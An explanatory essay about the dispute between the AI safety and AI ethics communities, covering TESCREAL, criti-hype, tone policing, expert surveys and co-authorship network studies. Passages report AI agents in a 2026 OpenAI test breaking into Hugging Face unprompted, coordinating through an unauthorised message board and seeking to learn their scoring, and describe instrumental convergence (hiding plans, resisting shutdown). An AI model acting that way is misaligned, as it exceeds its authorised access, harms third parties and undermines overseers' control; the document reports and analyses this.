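Whether discrimination counts as "safety" can determine whether an AI company has promised to do anything about it. Silva points to the safety frameworks in which companies set out the test results that would oblige them to act. These mostly cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and a finding of it goes to an independent ethics committee.

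### TESCREAL

The most elaborate label in the quarrel is TESCREAL, which Gebru coined with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who came to think longtermism deeply harmful. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance people), extropianism (spreading new kinds of minds through space), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman machines fairly soon), cosmism (close to extropianism), rationalism (the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

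Gebru and Torres set out their argument in an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, where they asked how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a leading goal of AI research. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, introduces that question with a joke about the "measly price" of seven trillion dollars, a figure it attributes to Altman.

Gebru and Torres trace the seven ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They distinguish two waves of eugenics, as does Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper. In the first wave, eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. In the second, they hoped to do it with genetic engineering and other new technology. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build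 AGI. As a result, in their view, the movement produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

The paper ends by recommending that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, and give up on a single system that supposedly knows everything. This engineering advice doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, so a safety researcher who rejected the rest of the paper could accept it.

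Critics usually object that Gebru and Torres condemn ideas for their origins, a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues that, by this reasoning, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be one too. The biologist Julian Huxley, a eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but we can't infer from that what a transhumanist believes today, let alone whether AI could escape human control.

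The objection is correct about the history but doesn't address the rest of the paper. Gebru and Torres claim that the prejudices persist and do damage now. According to Time, they also argue that the ideologies affect what their followers are willing to tolerate. These claims are a reply to the objection, since people can inherit attitudes as well as names, but they need present-day evidence. If a survey found that people who build AGI are no more racist or ableist than other engineers, the claim that the prejudices persist would be hard to defend, even if the history is accurate.

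Silva's paper says the exclusion of anti-Black racism from AI safety is "not an accident" but a product of the field's intellectual roots. But it also says the field leaves out ecological crises, which an inherited attitude to race wouldn't explain. A definition of safety built around sudden, enormous disasters might explain both omissions.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, objects instead that the seven ideologies don't form one creed. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it has blood on their hands. Yet both men assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, and Brennan concedes that the label can help outsiders by identifying such shared assumptions. In the same way, a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats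 both believe in elections.

Brennan objects that Torres treats a person who accepts one of the ideologies as if they accepted all seven. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become a posthuman. Even RU Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, writes that his attitude to people who take such ideas too seriously has "always been kind of 'are you for real?'" Globaia, which published a digest of the paper, cautions that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all of this. Bristow and colleagues note that Gebru and Torres themselves have said it is uncertain how far AI researchers endorse the ideologies.

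Some descriptions of the bundle ignore this caution. Bender says its followers consider present suffering "immaterial" next to the happiness of vast numbers of simulated people in the far future. But Brennan reports that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy support charities for people alive today as well as work on the far future, and that some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. "Immaterial" may fit a few philosophical arguments, but it does not describe how these funders and donors spend their money.

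The label's opponents use labels too. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called their 2024 defence of the seven movements "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Calling a critique a "conspiracy theory" also encourages readers to stop listening to it. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about their essay, one commenter thought it more worthwhile to think through the problems in the community's moral theories than to get "wound-up" about unfair portrayals. The thread also contains a sneer at Torres's "clickbait career".

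The TESCREAL label also obscures an agreement between Yudkowsky, to whom it is applied, and Torres, who helped invent it. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants, though their reasons are very different.

### Criti-hype

When Kapoor and Narayanan called the pause letter criti-hype, they used a word that the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong". The essay criticised academics and journalists who accept a company's claims about its product and turn the promised benefits into dangers; human extinction was not its main subject. For example, a social media company may tell advertisers that it can steer what people do. If a critic then warns that the company controls people's minds, and neither has checked whether the adverts work, the critic is repeating the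 company's untested claim.

Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his complaint that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology in public but then study the latest hyped inventions, which aren't yet widely used and so aren't causing those harms. Many of the people he had in mind were closer to AI ethics than to AI safety. The charge therefore applies to anyone who takes a vendor's word for what a system can do, including a critic of biased AI who assumes the system works as advertised.

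Critics who level the charge at talk of extinction usually add a claim about who benefits. Bristow and colleagues say such talk can help AI companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and drawing regulators towards distant dangers and away from copyright or surveillance. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a related argument that companies and investors can present building AGI as a moral duty, either because it carries terrible risks that someone responsible must manage or because it will transform civilisation. Andreessen even calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Both the warning and the promise assume that the technology will be immensely powerful.

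But a warning can help a company and still be true. A locksmith profits from warnings about burglary, and those warnings are sometimes accurate. In 1939, the warning that physicists might be able to build an atomic bomb was correct, even though it made physicists sound powerful.

To rebut a charge of criti-hype, someone has to show that the technology can do what the warning assumes, using evidence that doesn't come from the people selling it. The pause letter was vulnerable to the charge because the Future of Life Institute had relied partly on OpenAI's own report about GPT-4. Alexander's letter to Pinker contains both independent evidence and evidence from a seller. The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Later models could, and anyone with an account can check this. Alexander also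 says that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Until outside mathematicians have checked the proof, this is only OpenAI's account of its own product.

Bender argues that a good score on a finite set of test questions doesn't establish a general ability, and that AI systems need "severe" testing before anyone uses them. Many safety researchers would agree about the testing. Critics can apply the term "criti-hype" to any warning about a powerful technology, including a correct one, unless they say which capability they think is exaggerated and what test result would change their mind. If they did, the two sides could settle individual cases.

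### Is a call for civility tone policing?

Tone policing means responding to a complaint by objecting to how it was expressed. People who use the term argue that rules of politeness favour those who already have power. An executive who dislikes a paper can complain privately to its authors' manager, while the authors may only be able to apply pressure by complaining loudly in public. A rule against loud complaints therefore doesn't restrict the executive, who often gets to decide what counts as too loud.

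Gebru's departure from Google supports this argument. She and her co-authors had written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in academic prose, but Google still objected to it. She also sent colleagues an angry email about how the company treated its staff. Google gave that email as a reason to hasten her departure, telling her it fell short of what it expected of a manager.

She wasn't the only person punished for raising concerns about algorithmic harm. According to Bristow and colleagues, many of the companies that punished such people now invest heavily in the safety community's concerns, or at least say they take them seriously. Someone with that history may reasonably distrust a safety researcher who asks for a friendlier tone.

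But an effective altruist who asks for civility on a forum can't fire Gebru, and her case is much better evidence about companies than about strangers who find her tweets rude. Rules of civility don't always protect the powerful, either. Torres has received death threats, which Brennan reports and condemns, and nobody would call it tone policing to object to those. Safety researchers also say they have been punished socially and professionally for raising their concerns in good faith.

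The opposite argument is that contempt stops people from hearing a good point. Insulted readers respond to the insult instead, and colleagues who privately agree with the other side keep quiet because agreeing would look like joining in the abuse. Safety researchers make a similar complaint, that critics use pejoratives instead of fully worked-out arguments. The Daily Nous commenter's regret over his sharp words about the pause letter is a small piece of evidence for this argument.

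Other exchanges suggest that hostility can draw a substantive reply. After days of angry tweets about the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published a direct answer to the complaint that it ignored present harms. Alexander's hostile challenge to Pinker led to four written arguments and a detailed reply. In both cases the target had a public reputation to defend, which may be why the hostility worked. A researcher with fewer readers might get no reply. Neither case isolates the effect of tone, because nobody sent the same people the same argument politely to compare their responses. Experiments on readers can make that comparison.

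Both arguments are partly right. To help tell a fair request for civility from tone policing, readers can check whether the person who objected to the tone also answered the complaint. The Future of Life Institute did, at least on present harms. Someone who responds to evidence of a biased hiring system only by asking why its critics are so hostile has not answered the complaint.

The other community also objects to tone when it calls warnings "fearmongering" or "alarmism", since these words fault people for sounding frightened. If someone warns that AI could kill everyone and a critic replies only that this is alarmist, the critic is policing tone. In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors went further and explained what harm such language could do. But critics often make the charge of fearmongering without explaining the harm, and then they haven't answered the warning.

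Some people reject reconciliation. Bristow and colleagues mention critics who deny that there is value on "both sides", though they believe such critics are a minority. Others would cooperate, but on conditions that have little to do with politeness. Some in AI ethics, for example, want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A safety researcher could admit this without lowering their estimate of the danger.

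## Would they still disagree if everyone were polite?

The two communities would still disagree, though about less than their heated exchanges suggest. In a social media thread about critics of AI, Bender wrote that people who say blunt words "turn others away" often just mean that the words make them uncomfortable. If both communities softened their words anyway, they would still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, what current systems can do, whether faulty software or careless companies cause the harm, whose interests come first, and which remedies would work.

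### How likely is loss of control?

Häggström's argument for worry has two parts. First, engineers can build a machine far better than people at gaining power, perhaps soon. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so the human brain is unlikely to be the best one possible. Second, such a machine may pursue goals that nobody meant to give it. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, and almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine stays switched on, gathers resources and hides its plans, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence. The machine wouldn't need a robot body, because it could persuade or trick people into acting for it.

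Häggström admits that this isn't a proof. The critics' best reply is that nobody can tell from a chain of plausible steps how probable the outcome is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates that run from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Hinton) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). Such a wide range is a reason to distrust the estimates. There is no standard method for producing them, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, and no past case to check them against. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how society uses AI now, since any future has to develop from those conditions.

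Unreliable estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe don't show that the chance is low. A critic who calls it negligible is also giving an estimate, and has no better method for making one.

### What can current systems do?

Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. If she is right, "How capable is AI?" is a bad question, and people should instead ask what a particular program does and how anyone has tested that.

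Safety researchers care more about how models are changing. If flaws keep disappearing, a flaw in this year's model is weak evidence about next year's. Häggström adds that a long list of GPT-4's reasoning mistakes doesn't prove that it can't reason, since people make mistakes too.

Evidence has shifted the debate on this question more than on any of the others. Any prediction that language models would stay useless has proved wrong. In November 2026 Mother Jones described the leading models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics.

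That doesn't refute the rest of AI ethics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Have you also noticed that AI ethics people are more silent lately* complains that critics tied good arguments about transparency and responsibility to the weak claim that ChatGPT "is not that good, actually", which made it easy for people to reject everything. But the claims are logically separate. For example, if a company trains a model on an artist's work without her permission, she has a stronger complaint when the model works well.

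### Do faulty objectives or companies cause the harm?

In December 2022 Scott Alexander wrote that the leading AI companies "do not know how to control their AIs", and Häggström quotes the passage with approval. If Alexander is right, even an honest and well-regulated company could build something dangerous by accident. That possibility is the safety community's strongest reason for treating the problem as technical.

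The ethics community's strongest reply is that companies choose what to build, how fast to build it and who bears the consequences. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, cited reports that companies were investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the main technical agenda inadequate. Even a perfect method of controlling AI would not settle who gets to use that method, and a company could use it to make AI serve the company.

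One event in July 2026 supports both accounts. While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, they broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI had essentially left the agents unattended for days. The agents also did something nobody had told them to do, because OpenAI had trained them to achieve objectives and they went to great lengths to do so.

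The two sides could agree on all of that and still disagree about what would have happened at a more careful company. Many ethics researchers would expect proper supervision and outside inspection to prevent most such incidents, while many safety researchers would expect supervision to fail once the systems understand more than their supervisors.

Bristow and colleagues notice an odd reversal. Social problems are harder to solve than technical ones, yet the ethics researchers who study them believe that developers could do something about them. Safety researchers doubt that developers will solve the technical problems they study, even though these are within developers' reach.

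### Whose interests come first?

Bristow and colleagues describe the values behind AI safety as mainly utilitarian: protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. They describe the values behind AI ethics as egalitarian or prioritarian. (Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.)

This gap looks enormous if the argument for safety depends on trillions of future lives. But Häggström, who used to argue that way, now thinks that argument is "unnecessarily roundabout" in public debate. He prefers to say that AI could kill everyone alive, including our loved ones, within years. Someone who doesn't care about the distant future can accept this argument. So can a prioritarian, since extinction would kill the worst-off people along with everyone else.

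Even if everyone were polite, people would still disagree about how to weigh a possible catastrophe against a certain injury, and no experiment could settle the question. Suppose everyone agreed that the chance of extinction this century was 1%. Some people would multiply that by eight billion lives and put extinction first. Others would say that a man the police arrest today because of a faulty face-recognition match has a stronger claim than a possible victim.

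The two sides sometimes look further apart than they are because of how they quote each other. Hinton said that superhuman machines are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that the latter "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously cutting that ending. Whatever their reason, readers who see only the first half will think Hinton was more dismissive of bias and discrimination than he was.

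### Which remedies follow?

On paper, the two groups differ least in the policies they recommend. Safety researchers talk about agents and incentives while ethics researchers talk about fairness and accountability, but *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* concludes that this difference doesn't seem to affect their recommendations. Bristow and colleagues report, for instance, that both groups want impact assessments.

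The disagreement starts with who writes the rules. Leclerc reports in *Closing the Gap* that Gebru and others in AI ethics reject the idea that the two communities are natural allies. They think the safety community has already shaped regulation to fit its own priorities. In their view, a company can pass a test for dangerous capabilities and use the result to defend itself while its products keep hurting people. Regulators could make the tests cover discrimination too, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the people who designed them.

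They also disagree about where AI development should end up. According to Häggström, Torres considers superintelligence an inherently Western and colonial project, so even a perfectly controlled superintelligence would be bad, whereas many people in AI safety would be delighted by one. Torres and a safety researcher could therefore campaign for the same moratorium until somebody solved the control problem. Torres expects safety researchers to join the accelerationists then, which makes it hard to trust them as allies now.

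### Three heated statements in neutral words

In June 2023 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, dismissed existential risk from AI as "just science fiction" in a public debate. (She is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the reply to the pause letter.) A neutral version could be any of these:

- AI cannot cause human extinction.
- Nobody has described a believable way for AI to cause human extinction.
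- AI that could cause human extinction is too far off to worry about.

Each needs a different answer. The first needs an argument about the limits of machines, the second a detailed scenario that critics can challenge point by point, and the third forecasts that people can check over time. These are all matters of evidence, and a comparison with fiction doesn't settle them. Häggström remarks that someone in 1920 would have called a moon landing in 1969 science fiction. That is true, but many things in science fiction have never happened.

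The second statement comes from the other side. Bristow and colleagues report the worry that working only on biased algorithms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. In neutral words, the claim is that AI may soon kill everyone, so work on biased algorithms alone will achieve little of lasting value. Evidence bears on the first half, but the second half is partly a value judgment, because it assumes that sparing someone an injustice for a few years isn't worth much. Doctors who treat 90-year-olds don't share that assumption. The comparison also assumes that people who audit hiring software, for example, could do useful work on controlling AI instead, and someone would need evidence to show that.

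The third is Byrnes's description of the distraction claim as "a thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics". A neutral version would be "People who say that extinction distracts from present harms partly want to stop their rivals from gaining respect." Byrnes doubts that anyone thinks this explicitly but suggests that the motive may be unconscious. It may be impossible to tell whether a particular critic has this motive, since critics would deny it either way. An experiment could test whether people in general judge a warning more kindly when it comes from an ally.

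### What do AI experts believe?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked respondents how well they knew eight technical terms, half of them from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

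| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
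| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field finds two clusters of belief. People who think of AI as a controllable tool tend to believe it can be switched off and that the risks are overstated. People who think of it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. These are differences of substance that could arise without any rudeness. Yet most respondents, including many who thought the risks were overstated, wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

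The averages for safety researchers are unreliable. They are all exact sevenths, so they probably describe seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. More importantly, Field had no category for AI ethics researchers, so the division he measured among AI experts resembles the one between safety and ethics but isn't the same.

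Still, some of the written comments would fit in an AI ethics paper. One respondent worried less about evil AI than about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the real danger was "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as inequality and fake news.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who think an idea is silly seldom learn its vocabulary.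 And unfamiliarity doesn't explain the views of Gebru and Torres well, since they wrote a long paper on the history of these ideas.

Field also ran a small experiment that bears on tone. Between two rounds of questions, he randomly assigned each person one of four texts:

- an excerpt on the alignment problem by Stuart Russell
- an older warning about technology by Bill Joy
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
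- a Wired article that mentioned neither extinction nor artificial general intelligence

Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If an alarmed tone were putting experts off, Aschenbrenner's readers should have reacted differently from Russell's. However, the texts differed in content as well as tone. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

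### How did they come to disagree?

In July 2023 Bender objected to journalists who called the division a "schism". The word implies that something whole has broken apart and, as OODA Loop quotes her, "that such a whole once existed", which she called ahistorical.

History supports Bender, since the two fields have separate roots. Krueger recalls in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people used to group AI ethics with self-driving cars under "short-term safety", but that was a way of sorting topics and doesn't show that the researchers ever belonged to one community. Bender's own description of the two sides isn't neutral, since she associates one with "fantasies" and the other with "actual harms", but her point about the word "schism" doesn't depend on those phrases. It means that anyone who hopes to reunite the two communities has to build something new.

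Häggström calls the difference between AI safety and AI ethics "mostly one of emphasis", but he also names the reality of existential risk as a core issue, and a disagreement about that is more than a difference in emphasis. He had expected to find each side telling the other to get out of the limelight, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he spoke to objected to being told to stop talking, but rarely to what ethics researchers worked on.

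He offers three guesses, which he labels speculation, about why ethics researchers dismiss existential risk. Speakers who routinely joke about the Terminator may come to believe their own jokes. People who see society as a conflict between the privileged and the marginalised may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally. And safety researchers may have made the danger sound remote by talking so much about the distant future. He also says that ethics researchers rarely explain why the arguments for existential risk are wrong, but this claim is unfair to Bender, Kapoor and Narayanan.

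A simpler explanation for the lopsidedness he found is the factual disagreement itself, which would produce the same pattern even if both sides were equally polite. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is imaginary will see every hour spent on it as wasted, and so will ask people to stop. Someone who thinks bias is real but less serious than extinction has no reason to ask anyone to stop working on bias.

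Byrnes says the distraction claim makes no sense if taken literally. Nobody complains that talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, since news about one tends to create interest in the other. He thinks the difference is that the same people complain about both police problems, whereas different people warn about extinction and about bias. Acting on the risk of extinction would raise the status of people like Yudkowsky and lower that of people like Gebru, and their other claims would gain or lose credibility too.

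A commenter replied that Byrnes hadn't imagined the sceptic's position. To a sceptic, he said, the choice is between police corruption and demonic possession of the police, and a reformer who kept being asked about demons would reasonably call them a distraction. Byrnes answered that a reformer who saw the demon-hunters as allies would be more diplomatic, and would praise their anger at the police before changing the subject. The commenter liked this reply but wanted the reformer to say clearly that demons don't exist. He added that Gebru believes the safety community does more harm than good, for example by helping to start OpenAI, and that her hostility makes sense if she is right.

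Both men were courteous throughout and each conceded something, but they still disagreed at the end. By then they were again arguing about what is true of AI and of the people who warn about it. Status may well explain why some critics are so angry, but Byrnes hasn't shown that it explains what they believe.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Ahmed and colleagues examine how beliefs spread within AI safety. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the community's forums and takes a job building language models. Eventually she realises that one community has shaped her career, her reading and her sense of what matters. They call this an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They argue that its culture fuses moral convictions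 with factual claims, and that outsiders need to understand the culture to judge the claims. Grants from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund also strengthened the community in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt.

The show notes for a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, state her view more strongly. They describe a community sustained by a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing, and they attribute much of that urgency to American fear that China will build artificial general intelligence first.

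This is a plausible account of how people come to believe in the danger, but beliefs people learn from their friends can still be true. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study AI ethics in depth, so they can't show that AI ethics is any less of an epistemic community. Some people in AI safety already worry about adopting other people's opinions. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked participants to give their own views and avoid deferring to others. The field also no longer relies only on argument. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology meeting in August 2026, examines how safety researchers use experiments such as stress tests to make speculative risks tangible. Critics can repeat an experiment, whatever they think of the people who ran it.

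Leclerc blames funding. By his count, outside funders gave AI safety research roughly $110–130 million in 2024, about 60% of it from Open Philanthropy. In October 2025 ten progressive foundations announced $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI, whose focus areas include democracy and labour but not alignment. He thinks most researchers sincerely believe their criticisms of the other side, but those criticisms also make good funding pitches, so donors help sustain them.

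His example is a 2024 paper that found that many safety benchmarks really measure how capable a model is. By his account, ethics researchers took this as proof that safety research is for show, and safety researchers took it as a reason to build better benchmarks. Neither response produced a joint project. Funding may help explain why the quarrel lasts, but the Humanity AI money can't have started it, since the two sides were already fighting over the pause letter in 2023.

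### Did the events of 2026 change anyone's mind?

New evidence changed some minds, and the most dramatic was the Hugging Face attack. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test would score them.

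The attack shows that AI agents can break into a real company without anyone telling them to, but not that they could take over the world or that better supervision would have failed.

Several people say they have become more worried about AI. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a writer recalls reading Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022 and finding them convincing but not quite real. Until the attack, the writer privately doubted that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible in the next few years. In *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026), a blogger who had previously agreed with most points of view on AI declares that AIs "are already out of control". Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee, had already written in February that he "finally" felt the existential threat from AI, according to PJ Media's *Stop Downplaying the Threat of AI to Our Jobs and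 Society* (2026), which took the quotation from Axios.

Others who were already worried grew more worried. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His colleague Dean Ball called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo concluded that runaway AI progress would come in 2027 "after all".

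Most of the people who told Platformer why they hadn't changed their minds were social media users. One said the agents had done what OpenAI programmed them to do. Another, named only as Geoff, said the model wasn't sentient and had learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Platformer calls Geoff's objection beside the point, and that seems right, because a company has still been hacked even if the model learned how from stories about hackers. Some sceptics also worried that blaming the models would excuse OpenAI. That worry is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had its agents under control.

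*Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* overstates its case when it claims that, until the attack, you could still call such risks hypothetical "with a straight face". A critic can accept everything in METR's report and still regard extinction as hypothetical, because a break-in at one company is a much smaller event than everyone dying.

None of the people named here as changing their minds is a prominent AI ethics researcher. Bender repeated her objections in January and May 2026, both before the attack, so those statements can't show whether it changed her mind. Mother Jones says that some formerly sceptical observers have "partially changed tune", but doesn't name them.

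A second kind of evidence concerns whether AI is speeding up its own development, a step in many arguments that humans could lose control of AI. On 5 November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, measured by tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important data. OpenAI then published fuller data on its own models and found only a small increase on a similar measure.

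One sceptic of runaway AI progress complained that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and fears that AI could soon overpower humanity, agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence. They disagree about how fast AI will improve, and Anthropic has data that could help settle the question.

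## What do publication records show about the split?

Roytburg and Miller used publication records to map who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of papers to see how each field treats the other's ideas. Both studies found little contact between the fields. Neither measured tone, so their results are better evidence of the size of the split than of its cause.

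### How Roytburg and Miller built their map

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

Most of those papers have nothing to do with safety or ethics, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact" and "worker surveillance". In a test on 225 hand-sorted papers, the search caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false positive rates were 41% and 56%, so it also let in many papers on other subjects. A language model then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 11,831 papers and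 judged whether safety or ethics was the main topic, which left 6,442 papers. Two people checked a sample of 120 of these decisions and mostly agreed with them.

Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety terms (2,874 papers), "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics terms (2,959), and "mixed" if it matched both (609). They then labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, which is why about half of authors with two or more papers are mixed, although fewer than 10% of papers are. Stray matches are likely, since the safety terms include "testing" and the ethics terms include "copyright".

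The safety half of the map is also much broader than the community that worries about extinction. In their instructions to the language model, Roytburg and Miller's example of a safety paper was one presenting a new method for making language models less likely to produce harmful content. Many engineers work on such methods without having any view about extinction. The map also leaves out preprints and blog posts, so it misses much of what the safety community writes. It therefore separates two kinds of research, but only roughly separates the people who quarrelled over the pause letter.

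### More than four links in five

Roytburg and Miller report that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links join two people in safety or two people in ethics. This share of links within the same group is called homophily.

That is well above chance. If people in groups of these sizes picked their co-authors at random, only about half of the links would stay within a group. But part of the excess comes from the way Roytburg and Miller labelled people. Suppose an author who has written only safety papers writes one about biased hiring software with an ethics researcher. The new paper counts towards her own label, so she stops being a pure safety author and becomes a mixed one. Two authors with pure and opposite labels can't have written a paper together in this data, because the joint paper would have changed at least one of the labels. (This assumes that the links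 and the labels come from the same papers, as they appear to.)

Yet Roytburg and Miller do count links between the two groups. For each such link, they find about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83%, are within a group. This calculation includes no third group, so they must have assigned at least some of the mixed authors to safety or ethics, and they don't explain how. Since mixed authors make up half of the network, a different rule could change the result considerably. Roytburg and Miller tested for chance by shuffling the labels, but this doesn't correct for the problem, because shuffling separates people who share a label only because they share a paper.

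They also made a second map that avoids the problem. Its dots are papers, and a link joins two papers that share an author. They labeled each paper by its own keywords, regardless of who wrote it. Homophily is lower on this map, at 71.2%, compared with about half for random pairing, as before. This is probably the fairer figure, and it still shows that people tend to stick to one field.

In the second map, only 46.5% of the links from safety papers lead to other safety papers, so by this count a safety paper shares an author with an ethics paper more often than with another safety paper. This is hard to reconcile with the "deeply insular" structure that Roytburg and Miller describe. They attribute the low figure to a small number of people who publish in both fields, which is plausible, because one person with ten papers in each field creates a hundred links between the two.

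### How different is the map from a random one?

Roytburg and Miller compared the map of authors with two kinds of scrambled network. For one, they kept every link and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. For the other, they kept each author's number of links but chose at random which authors were linked.

Roytburg and Miller examined how far contact between the fields depends on a few people. The shortest path between two researchers is the smallest chain of co-authors that connects them. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and Roytburg and Miller call the network extremely fragile. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, however, the figure is still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people write with many others, and has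 little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

The figure falls further, to 38.3%, when the links are random. This shows that AI researchers cluster around prolific colleagues more than they would by chance, but it doesn't show that the clustering follows the divide between the two fields. For the best-connected 5% of authors, the three figures are 88.1%, 86.4% and 77.0%.

They also cite as evidence of fragility that the share of paths running through the top 1% drops to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. The same happens in both kinds of scrambled network, so this result doesn't support their claim.

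They also measured how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors can connect.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, 16.9% of mixed pairs (one safety author and one ethics author) are connected, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were shuffled. That gap is not large, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Also at five steps, an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. The safety authors stand out in the table for how closely they are connected to one another. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a field is small enough to be due to chance.

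### "Not merely rhetorical but structural"

Roytburg and Miller concluded in December 2025 that the divide is "not merely rhetorical but structural". The abstract of the version published in July 2026 no longer contains that phrase but still refers to "institutional silos".

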